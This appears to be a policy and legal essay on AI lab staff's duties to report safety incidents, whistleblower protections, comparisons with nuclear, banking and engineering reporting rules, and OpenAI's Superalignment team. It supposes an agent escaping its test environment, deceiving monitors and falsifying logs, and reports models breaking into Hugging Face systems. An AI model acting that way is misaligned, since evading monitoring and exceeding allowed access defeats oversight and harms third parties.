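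At 9:00 on Monday, the legal deadlines for reporting have probably not started. The connection could be a configuration mistake, nobody is hurt, and there is no sign of deception. An agent leaving its test environment does not by itself meet the American definitions.

By 15:00 the company knows that the agent deceived its monitoring. In California and New York this counts only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and experts could disagree about that. If the facts do support a reasonable belief that it does, the deadlines are as follows:

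| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York, only if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering that risk, here on Monday at 15:00 | Tuesday 12 January, 15:00 |
| New York, standard report | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief, Monday at 15:00 | Thursday 14 January, 15:00 |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | Becoming aware of the model's part in the breach, Monday at 15:00 | Saturday 16 January |
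| California, standard report | Discovering the incident, Monday at 15:00 | Tuesday 26 January |

The company might argue that New York's 72 hours began only when the committee reached its conclusion on Wednesday. That argument would probably fail, because it would make the law's words about reasonable belief pointless. It has a better chance in California, where it would move the deadline to 28 January.

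If the agent runs on an unreleased model, the company may argue that it has nothing to report by the EU deadline, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But signatories of the code have promised to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development.

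Suppose the engineer assumes on Monday that the connection is a mistake and first mentions it at a team meeting on Thursday morning. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn about matters within their jobs. If the engineer was responsible for watching the agent and the falsified log was already on the screen, New York could argue that the 72 hours began on Monday morning and have just run out. If the engineer saw only an odd connection, the 72 hours probably start later. Either way, by Thursday the agent has had three more days on other people's computers, and some of the evidence may be gone.

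To meet the deadlines, the company must have given its staff a few instructions well before that Monday:

- Anyone who sees an agent acting outside its test environment should tell a named on-call contact within the hour, without first working out whether the event fits a legal definition.
- They should note the time and leave the logs intact.
- The on-call contact should have the power to stop the agent, bring in security staff and lawyers the same day, and call the emergency services at night or at a weekend.

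This is a small extra duty for an engineer whose job is to make training runs faster. The company could fairly discipline someone who deliberately ignored the instruction, but not someone who failed to recognise a critical safety incident, because recognising one takes legal and technical judgement that the company should supply.

### Who can report under SB 53, and to whom

SB 53 also has a whistleblower chapter, and its main protections are for a covered employee, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A protected disclosure may go to:

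- the California Attorney General, including through a hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate or use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. It also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office accepts incident reports from members of the public.

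Large developers must also run an internal channel that lets covered employees report anonymously. The company must send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and share reports and responses with directors and officers at least once a quarter. It need not share a report with a director or officer accused in it. These requirements are stricter than OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies, but they cover fewer people.

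A member of a team that tests models for dangerous abilities is plainly a covered employee, but an engineer who speeds up training runs probably isn't. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for protection. "Illusion" is too strong a word for employees who are still covered, but it is fair for an engineer who may read about new AI whistleblower rights and assume they apply to everyone.

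The case for a narrow group is that risk staff see the most sensitive information and can best judge it, and that a company may reasonably worry about other staff disclosing secrets they only half understand. That worry is weak here because the permitted recipients are government officials and people inside the company. Engineers may also qualify for the group. If a company orders all of them to watch for incidents, they can argue that it has made them responsible for addressing that risk, though no court seems to have ruled on this yet.

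SB 53 requires companies to notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities" under the whistleblower rules. Those rules give employees rights but impose no responsibilities on them, so a company would misdescribe the law if its notice told staff that SB 53 personally obliges them to report.

### Section 1102.5 and dangers that break no law

Employees outside the covered group can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, a whistleblower law that applies to every industry. It protects reports to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a breach of a statute or regulation.

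SB 53 made this older law more useful to AI staff. A large developer that skips a test required by its published framework may now be violating a statute as well as breaking its own promise. An engineer who reports the skipped test therefore has a good claim to protection under section 1102.5, even if the engineer isn't a covered employee under SB 53. The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that there was a violation, not proof.

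Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law. If a manager orders the engineer to skip the next required test, the engineer may refuse. Refusing is riskier than reporting, though, because the section protects employees who refuse to do something that would result in a violation, and an employee who is sincerely mistaken about the law may not be protected.

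The main gap in protection is for employees who report dangers that are legal. Suppose the company runs every test in its framework, but an engineer comes to believe that the tests would miss a model capable of helping to build a biological weapon. A covered employee could rely on SB 53 if the danger were specific and substantial enough, but the engineer would have nothing to report under section 1102.5, because a poor test isn't necessarily illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter in June 2024. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

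New York closes much of this gap, although the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. The state's general law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects employees who report an activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law. It also protects employees who object to the activity or refuse to take part in it. Former employees and many contractors have the same protections.

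Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. This isn't required if the danger is imminent and serious, if evidence is likely to be destroyed, or if the supervisor already knows and won't act. This seems a fair compromise, because the company usually gets a chance to correct a mistake before the government hears of it, and the employee doesn't have to wait while evidence disappears.

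### When finding risks is the job

Duty speech is what employees say or write as part of their assigned work. It can cause trouble for the people whose reports matter most under a safety law. If a risk analyst reports a dangerous model, the company can say that the analyst was just doing the job and that nobody treated the report as whistleblowing. The same report from an accountant would be obviously unusual.

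In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, had written a memo warning that a search warrant rested on false statements, and said his office punished him for it. The ruling doesn't govern private companies, whose staff have no First Amendment claim against their employer. But some courts have used similar reasoning in cases under employment statutes, out of concern that employees whose job is to write critical reports would otherwise be almost impossible to discipline.

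California and New York have rejected that reasoning in their general whistleblower laws, which apply whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job. SB 53 doesn't address this, but it covers employees based on their work on risk and protects what they tell their managers. Excluding reports made as part of the job would leave very little of that protection.

It can still be hard to prove that a company dismissed someone for a report. A risk analyst might write twenty critical reports a year, and if the analyst is then dismissed, any one of them could be the reason, or none. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell whether those concerns led to her dismissal. OpenAI said that they did not, and that she had discriminated against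 a male employee, which she denies.

SB 53 makes such disputes somewhat easier for covered employees. They must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Courts can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's action would frighten other covered employees into silence.

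A risk analyst can mark a serious warning as a safety report under SB 53 and send it through the official channel as well as to the manager. This may feel too formal to someone who writes warnings every week, but it makes the report harder to pass off as routine.

### Testimony that the Federal Trade Commission can compel

These laws let employees decide whether to come forward, but a government investigation can take that decision away. In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency wanted documents on recent safety incidents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that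 the agency also demanded testimony on 26 October.

The FTC sent the testimony demands to Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received them as well. That doesn't show it has called ordinary engineers, but its powers aren't limited to executives. An engineer would generally receive a formal demand, could bring a lawyer, and would testify under oath, where lying is a crime. If the engineer refused, the FTC would first have to ask a federal court to order compliance, and defying that order could bring punishment for contempt. The engineer could still decline to give answers that might incriminate them.

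A confidentiality agreement does not excuse an engineer from testifying. The engineer owes this duty to the state, and the company cannot waive it or punish the engineer for testifying honestly. New York's general whistleblower law expressly protects testimony to a public body investigating illegal or dangerous conduct, and California's section 1102.5 protects testimony about suspected violations of law.

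In an investigation, the company can reasonably tell staff to preserve documents and ask them to meet its lawyers during working hours, but it can't tell them what to say. Those lawyers represent the company, whose interests may differ from an employee's, particularly if it intends to blame an individual. If their interests do differ and the company wants the employee's help, it should offer to pay for an independent lawyer.

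### Proposals in Congress

The United States still has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report certain dangers to public safety, public health or national security even when no law has been broken, which would fill the main gap in section 1102.5, but it wouldn't require them to report. The bill was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand the pending whistleblower bills. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

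Members of Congress had introduced dozens of other AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The best-known proposals place duties on companies. The FRONTIER Act would bring in audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI firms a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. None of these reported provisions would penalise an engineer for failing to report a hazard.

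The Senate draft could still affect engineers because it would override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, it might remove SB 53's protections for covered employees without replacing them. Section 1102.5 isn't an AI law and would probably survive, but it would protect fewer reports, since skipping a test the company had promised to run might no longer be illegal.

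## Nuclear power, banking and engineering: staff who must report hazards

The AI laws of California, New York and the EU put the duty to report on companies. In several older industries, lawmakers and professional bodies have put part of that duty on individuals, who may be fined, face criminal charges or lose their careers if they keep quiet. Under most of these rules, ordinary employees have to tell their employer, and only a few senior people have to tell the government.

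### Nuclear power: officers must report and anyone may

Part 21 of the US nuclear regulations (eCFR, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, 1977) covers companies that build, run or supply nuclear facilities. Their directors and responsible officers must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when they get "information reasonably indicating" a defect or a breach of the rules that could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the public's protection. A responsible officer is a president, vice-president or other person with executive authority over the work.

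A technician who finds a faulty valve has no duty under Part 21 to call the NRC. Instead, the company must have procedures that get the news to the top:

1. Staff document a deviation, which is a departure from the technical requirements in a purchase contract or an approved design.
2. The company has 60 days to evaluate whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report.
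3. If the hazard is real, a director or responsible officer must hear of it within five working days.
4. That person must notify the NRC within two days and in writing within 30. They may ask someone else to do it but remain responsible.

The evaluation and the first notification can take almost ten weeks, and the 60 days begin only when someone completes the paperwork that identifies the problem. That is slow compared with New York's 72 hours for AI incidents, but Part 21 mainly covers faulty parts and designs. Operators of running plants report events under separate rules.

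A director or officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC can face a civil penalty, and a wilful violation can be a crime. Someone who honestly misjudges a defect faces much less legal risk than someone who hides one. Everyone other than directors and officers may report voluntarily. The NRC accepts collect calls from them and withholds their names as far as the law allows.

Section 50.7 of the same regulations protects far more people than Part 21 requires to report. It covers employees who report a possible violation to the NRC. According to an NRC paper on changes to the law, Congress extended the protection to employees who raise concerns with their employer, testify, or refuse to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out that it is unlawful. It also extended the deadline for complaining to the Department of Labor from 30 days to 180.

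Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the protection does not make an employee who raises a concern immune from discipline for legitimate reasons, so the employee and the company can still dispute the reason for a dismissal. Employers also have to know about the protection. In 1984, six years after Congress first passed it, the NRC warned that some recent complaints might have arisen because employers were unaware of their responsibilities. Companies must now post a notice where employees will see it on their way to or from work.

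Another part of the nuclear regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Employee protection*, contains a matching rule. It forbids employment and settlement agreements that would even discourage an employee from giving safety information to the NRC. SB 53 also restricts such contracts, but mainly for covered employees, whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents.

### Banking: staff answer questions and senior managers volunteer information

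The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has conduct rules that bind individuals as well as firms. They cover almost everyone at a financial firm except ancillary staff, such as cleaners and security guards. In *Individual Conduct Rules (Tier 1)*, the recruiter FD Capital says they would cover more than 950 people in a firm of 1,000.

Rule 3 of the FCA's *Individual conduct rules* requires staff to be "open and cooperative" with regulators. Under the FCA's *Specific guidance on conduct rules*, only people whose responsibilities include reporting to the regulator have to report problems to it directly. For everyone else, rule 3 mostly means responding to the regulator's requests, including requests to attend interviews and hand over documents. They may decline for a good reason, such as the right not to incriminate themselves.

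The FCA makes a sensible exception for anyone who tries to influence a decision against reporting or to obstruct a report. It treats that person as having taken on responsibility for the decision. A trader who talks a compliance officer out of filing a report can't later argue that reporting was the compliance officer's job.

Rule 2, which requires skill, care and diligence, does more to make staff speak up inside the firm. Staff can break it by failing to give the firm material information if they knew, or should have known, about the information and the need to provide it. A bank employee who noticed that a colleague had skipped a required check on a trading algorithm would often have to tell the bank, but would not have to tell the FCA.

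Senior managers have to volunteer information that the regulator would reasonably expect to receive. If a matter is another senior manager's responsibility, they may assume that person is dealing with it, but if they aren't sure, they have to ask. In April 2026 the FCA added guidance that senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that employees and contractors who learn of a reportable matter pass it on, so that it reaches the FCA promptly. Staff therefore need to know where to send a report.

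The FCA also holds individuals responsible for retaliation. Under guidance dated September 2026, anyone who seriously disadvantages a colleague for complying with rule 3, or for using the firm's whistleblowing procedures, breaches the rule on integrity. When a firm disciplines someone for breaking a conduct rule, it must tell the FCA. The regulator can then fine that person or ban them from working in the industry, and the firm risks losing money too.

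### Workplace safety: a duty on every employee

Section 7 of the UK's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employees to take reasonable care of themselves and of others whom their work may affect, and to cooperate with their employer on legal safety requirements. It does not expressly require them to report hazards.

Under regulation 14 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999*, employees must tell the employer, or a colleague responsible for safety, about any serious and immediate danger and any shortcoming in the safety arrangements. The duty applies only if the problem affects their own safety or arises from their own work, and only if nobody has reported it already. It covers what a person with the same training would reasonably consider a danger or shortcoming, so an apprentice need not notice everything that a safety inspector would.

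Article 13 of the European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* likewise obliges workers to report serious and immediate danger, and to cooperate for as long as it takes to make the workplace safe. Employers remain responsible for safety whatever their workers do or fail to do. They must provide safety training during working hours at their own expense, and give the workers they put in charge of safety enough time and the necessary means. Workers who think the employer's measures are inadequate may appeal to the safety authority.

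The directive also lets employees take appropriate steps on their own if they see serious and imminent danger to anyone and can't reach a superior. The employer may not penalise them unless they acted carelessly or negligently. A similar rule at an AI company would protect an engineer who couldn't reach a manager and shut down an agent that seemed to be attacking a hospital's computers, even if the agent later proved harmless.

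Regulation 14 already applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London, but it will rarely help with model safety. These laws are mainly about accidents at work, and a skipped test on a model seldom puts anybody's health in immediate danger.

### Engineers, programmers and lawyers

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American association, asks more of its members than a bank or nuclear plant must ask of ordinary staff. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers life or property, NSPE's code of ethics requires the engineer to notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". If the employer insists on plans that don't conform to engineering standards, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. The duty of confidentiality doesn't apply where the code requires disclosure. NSPE also hosts a report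 on flood defences that puts the duty to public safety above the natural desire to keep one's job.

In one ethics case published by NSPE, an engineer rejected a shipment of a product, and the engineer's supervisor, also a professional engineer, overruled the decision. When the engineer went to senior management, the supervisor fired the engineer for insubordination. The engineer then told a federal agency about the danger to the public. The wording of the code seems to make telling the agency a duty rather than an option. The code can't give the engineer the job back, but it also binds the supervisor, who may have to justify the decision to fellow engineers.

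The code closest to AI work comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals. It obliges them to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". Under the code, whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders don't act, though the code also warns against careless reporting. "Any signs" is so broad that someone whose job is to attack models might see many in a single day.

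ACM accepts complaints against its members, typically within 180 days of the alleged violation. Don Gotterbarn, who led the code's 2018 revision, said that some members had faced discipline or expulsion under the previous code but that "it didn't happen a lot", according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). Expulsion doesn't stop a member from working, and researchers who never joined have no membership to lose.

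The American Bar Association's model rule, quoted in the ABA Journal's *Should it be an ethical obligation to report other lawyers*, requires lawyers to inform the professional authority when they know of another lawyer's violation that raises a substantial question about that lawyer's honesty or fitness. Guidance from the Colorado Supreme Court stresses that the duty applies only when the lawyer knows of the violation, not when they just suspect it. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Reporting professional misconduct* provides that confidential client information stays confidential. State rules vary a good deal. According to the insurer CNA, Iowa and Kansas require lawyers to report any misconduct, however slight, while in Washington and Georgia they only "should" report.

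The best-known case involves James Himmel, an Illinois lawyer whose client said that her previous lawyer had stolen money from her. Himmel never reported the allegation. He argued that the client had asked him not to, apparently because a report might make the money harder to recover. Legal Ethics Texas' *When is a lawyer required to report the misconduct or potential misconduct* notes that this defence failed. The Supreme Court of Illinois suspended him from practice for a year.

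Lawyers must report only when they have knowledge, while nuclear officers must report when they have reasonable indications. The difference makes sense because an accusation can ruin a person, and a false alarm about a valve leads only to an unneeded inspection. AI companies could likewise ask staff to report hazards on reasonable suspicion, but to accuse a colleague of misconduct only when they know what the colleague did. The engineer who sees a gap in the logs could report that a required test seems to be missing.

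### What a licence adds

Himmel couldn't escape his suspension by changing firms, because nobody may practise law in Illinois without a licence. The licence requirement gives a professional duty its force, and it can also help an employee who wants to refuse an instruction. "I could lose my licence" is a better answer to an impatient manager than "I disagree", particularly when the next person the manager asks would have to say the same.

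AI researchers have no licensing body. A researcher dismissed for hiding a failed test can join a competitor, and one who refuses to hide it has no professional body to appeal to. Extending engineering licences to AI researchers would take more than adding AI to the list of licensed disciplines. State boards, not NSPE, issue the licences, and California exempts most engineers other than civil engineers when they work on their own company's products. The exemption expressly includes research and development companies.

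Licensing has drawbacks too. A board can punish the wrong person, and a company could use a complaint to threaten a critic. Requiring credentials would also keep out capable people who learned the work without a conventional degree.

### Comparing the duties

| Who has the duty | Trigger | Recipient | Penalty for silence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors and responsible officers of US nuclear firms | Information reasonably indicating a serious defect or breach | NRC | Civil penalty if they knew; prosecution if wilful | Section 50.7, which also covers ordinary employees |
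| Most staff of UK financial firms | A regulator's question, or material information the firm should have | The firm, or the regulator if it asks | Discipline, a fine or a ban | Anyone who retaliates breaks the conduct rules |
| UK employees | Serious and immediate danger, or a gap in safety arrangements | Employer or a colleague responsible for safety | Prosecution, at least in theory | Employment law |
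| NSPE members | Someone overrules them and endangers life or property | Employer or client, and an appropriate authority | Discipline; loss of a licence where state rules are similar | None from the code itself |
| ACM members | Any sign of a system risk that might cause harm | Leaders, then possibly outsiders | Expulsion, rarely | None from the code itself |
| US lawyers, in most states | Knowledge of another lawyer's serious misconduct | Professional authority | Suspension or loss of the licence | Varies by state |

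Lawmakers regulating AI could copy the nuclear industry's rule that a named executive is personally responsible for notifying the regulator. SB 53 and the RAISE Act fine large developers, but $1 million is a small sum for a frontier AI company, though not for the executive who decides whether to report. Executives who are liable for what they know may avoid learning about hazards, so the FCA also makes senior managers responsible for getting reports from their staff. AI companies would need both rules.

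The FCA's treatment of people who obstruct a report would also work well. If a product manager pressed the safety team to call an incident minor until after a launch, the manager would share responsibility for the missing report. Regulation 14's exemption for problems that somebody has already reported would work well too, because it would save twenty engineers from describing the same failure. They would need a way to check whether a problem had been reported, such as a list of open reports that doesn't name the people who made them.

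Employers can give staff time to report any hazard and keep contracts free of clauses that discourage reporting, even if people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Where AI lacks a settled standard

Part 21 works because components such as valves have specifications. A technician can measure a valve and record that it is the wrong size, and specialists can then work out whether the error matters. AI companies can divide the work the same way when a written rule requires a test. If the test doesn't happen, the engineer reports that, and specialists decide whether the omission is dangerous.

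But the specification for an AI model is often the company's own safety framework, which the company can rewrite, whereas a nuclear operator can't get rid of a defect by editing its own licence. The hazard is also harder to evaluate, because there is no agreed figure for how much help a model must give a would-be weapon maker before the model counts as defective, and two competent researchers can disagree about the same test results.

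NSPE's rule for overruled engineers therefore doesn't work well for AI companies. An engineer who is overruled about a bridge can often point to a load calculation or a published standard, but safety researchers at AI companies are overruled about risks that nobody can yet measure well. If they had to notify an authority every time, regulators would receive more disagreements than they could handle and would be no better able to settle them. A protected right to go to the authority suits such cases better than a duty.

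A duty to report would be fair where the danger is easier to recognise. Staff don't need a theory of AI risk to see that an agent has broken into another company's server or that someone has stolen a model's weights.

### Proposals for licences and oaths

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes requiring a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would develop technical and ethical standards for different fields and police one another. Sharma blames much of the harm from AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to, and hopes a profession could take control of design away from companies. *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026) reports that Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, also expects an ethics code to help developers resist pressure for profit.

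The idea has gained other supporters. Thompson (2026), in *It's time tech professionals had a standard to adhere to*, called for a Hippocratic oath for technology. After Microsoft offered to buy out 27 per cent of its workforce, Bellack (2026) suggested in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification* that AI is making licensing more likely. Bellack expects junior engineers' training to look more like that of licensed professions as AI takes over their work.

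An oath alone would change little. Doctors who harm patients fear the medical board, which can stop them from practising, much more than they fear breaking their oath. The ACM's code already contains most of what an AI oath would include.

Sharma's plan is stronger because it includes the licence. It also addresses the lack of standards by having the profession write them, as other professions have done. But many of the people qualified to write them work for the few companies whose products they would judge. A licence for commercial products might also miss models that companies use only internally, even though an unreleased agent can do damage if it gets out of its test environment.

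A narrower scheme would license only the people who approve the training or release of the most capable models. NSPE's code forbids engineers from signing plans that weren't prepared under their direction and control, and a similar rule could apply to whoever approves a model. When AI agents have written much of the code, that person could honestly sign only if the company had given them the time, staff and access to check it.

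## OpenAI's Superalignment team: safety work without the means to do it

Safety researchers can't do their jobs without time, staff and computing power, and the company decides how much of each they get. OpenAI, for example, created its Superalignment team in July 2023 with a public promise of resources and dissolved it in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. One of them said the team had struggled to get computing power. It is hard to see how safety work can be an individual employee's duty if the company controls the resources it requires.

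### A promise of 20 per cent

The team's task was to find ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* that such AI could arrive within the decade and might even lead to human extinction, and that the company had no solution for controlling it. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research (research on making AI follow human intentions) about as well as a person, test it, and then run it on a huge scale. That would take a lot of computing power, or compute, and OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to the problem over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

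*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source familiar with the team's work who said that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised the compute to a research problem rather than to the team, and it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted chips that other groups used.

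OpenAI still had three years to provide the chips it had promised when it dissolved the team, at least on the loosest reading of the promise. But researchers can't plan experiments around chips that might arrive in the fourth year. A company that wants public credit for a promise should say what would count as breaking it.

### Refused requests and two departures

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20 per cent. It received a much smaller share through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team did publish experiments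 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever then stopped working at OpenAI, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win its share of compute.

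Leike announced his resignation in May 2024, the same week Sutskever left. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models in development over theories about controlling future ones. That is a reasonable approach to safety research, but it doesn't answer the complaint about compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Nobody has published the figures, and all six sources were anonymous, so the size of the shortfall remains unknown. The sources agree with Leike on the main point, though, and Altman and Brockman did not deny it in their reply.

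OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other research teams, saying this was better than keeping them cloistered. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* took that reason seriously but granted that critics had grounds for scepticism. Researchers who work beside the people building a model can catch problems earlier than a separate team can, but they also have a new manager, who may care more about the next launch.

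### Safety teams since 2024

More safety researchers soon left OpenAI. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight, including the cofounder John Schulman. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that relentless pressure to release new products had strained the company's research and safety teams. OpenAI had timed the demonstration of its GPT-4o model to upstage an event at Google, and a date chosen that way is harder to move when a safety team needs another week.

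At the end of 2024, OpenAI told Rosie Campbell that it would dissolve her team, AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as people. Its members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted, and she left. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified about this in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She also said Superalignment ended in late 2024, which conflicts with press reports from May 2024. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the judge later dismissed Musk's claims.

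The status of a third team, Preparedness, is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the team still exists and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. Specialists may well understand each risk better this way. But a model could be worrying because of how its abilities combine, and Constantin objects that no single team now assesses the risks together. Jain could do this if she has the time and staff.

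Rivals have reorganised too. Schiffer and Newton (2023) reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that Microsoft had cut its ethics and society team but kept a central office for responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of the members to work on generative AI. Anthropic, by contrast, hired Leike in May 2024 to continue the kind of research he had led at OpenAI.

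### When a company orders staff to work on safety

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. During the pause, it redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that the new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work".

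An order like this adds a duty for someone hired to make models faster or more capable, but it is fair. Securing the systems an engineer trains models on clearly concerns the job, so California's Labor Code probably requires the engineer to do it. OpenAI also paused some model training to make time for the work. If it had kept every deadline and told staff to fit the safety work in, the order would have been much less reasonable. It would also be unfair to mark engineers down at their next review for features they didn't build during the pause.

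An employer generally decides what its staff work on. This is why OpenAI could move training engineers to safety in 2026, and why it could also move Superalignment's researchers away from the work they had joined to do. The researchers could refuse and leave, but they had no general legal right to keep their projects.

OpenAI has added a more demanding duty for people who respond to its automated safety alerts. After the most severe alerts, they have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, and they have the power to do so. The duty also needs a rota, so the same few people aren't awake every night, and a promise that nobody will suffer for pausing an expensive run that turns out to be harmless.

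Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the new monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed for the work it covers. That isn't comparable with the 20 per cent promised in 2023, which was a share of the company's compute for long-term research. But the monitoring shows that OpenAI can find compute for safety when its leaders decide that training can't go on without it. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

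### Can anyone owe work they lack the means to do?

According to the philosophical principle "ought implies can", nobody can be obligated to do something they are unable to do. If an experiment needs a thousand chips and the company provides fifty, the researcher has no duty to run it and deserves no blame for not running it.

The principle excuses the researcher but not OpenAI's leaders, who had the compute and chose to use it elsewhere. They may have had good reasons, since every team wants more chips and the company needs products to pay for them. In court, Campbell acknowledged that commercial AI products need computing power too. A company can fairly refuse a particular request on those grounds, but it can't then blame the team for slow progress or keep taking credit for a commitment it isn't funding.

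An employee who can't do the work can usually still say so. Suppose a manager tells an engineer on Tuesday to confirm that a new model has passed a required safety test before its launch on Friday. The test needs two days on 500 chips, and the manager has none to spare. The engineer can ask for the chips in writing, tell whoever approves the launch that the test hasn't happened, and refuse to record it as passed. This might take an hour, and it is fair to expect it of anyone whose job includes the test. The engineer doesn't owe the company a night spent hunting for spare chips, and usually has no authority to stop the launch.

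Objecting may not change the outcome, but it can prevent executives from later claiming that nobody warned them. Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't doing enough about security. The executives answered that tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to be released on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), The Straits Times' republication of a New York Times investigation. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. It is unclear whether stronger security would have prevented the break-in.

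The duty to object weakens as the personal risk of objecting grows. The people who spoke to Kahn about Superalignment stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, shares they had already earned, or both. An internal note about a missing test carries much less risk than a public complaint about the budget, so a company can reasonably expect staff to write the note even though they have no duty to complain publicly.

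### What technology workers say they can change

Research on the wider technology industry suggests that these limits are common. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents, most of them software engineers. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Many people could recognise a problem but lacked the power to resolve it, even though software engineers have more bargaining power than most workers. Insecure personal circumstances and company incentives held them back. The paper concludes that training people to spot ethical issues isn't enough, and that staff need more power to act, particularly as a group.

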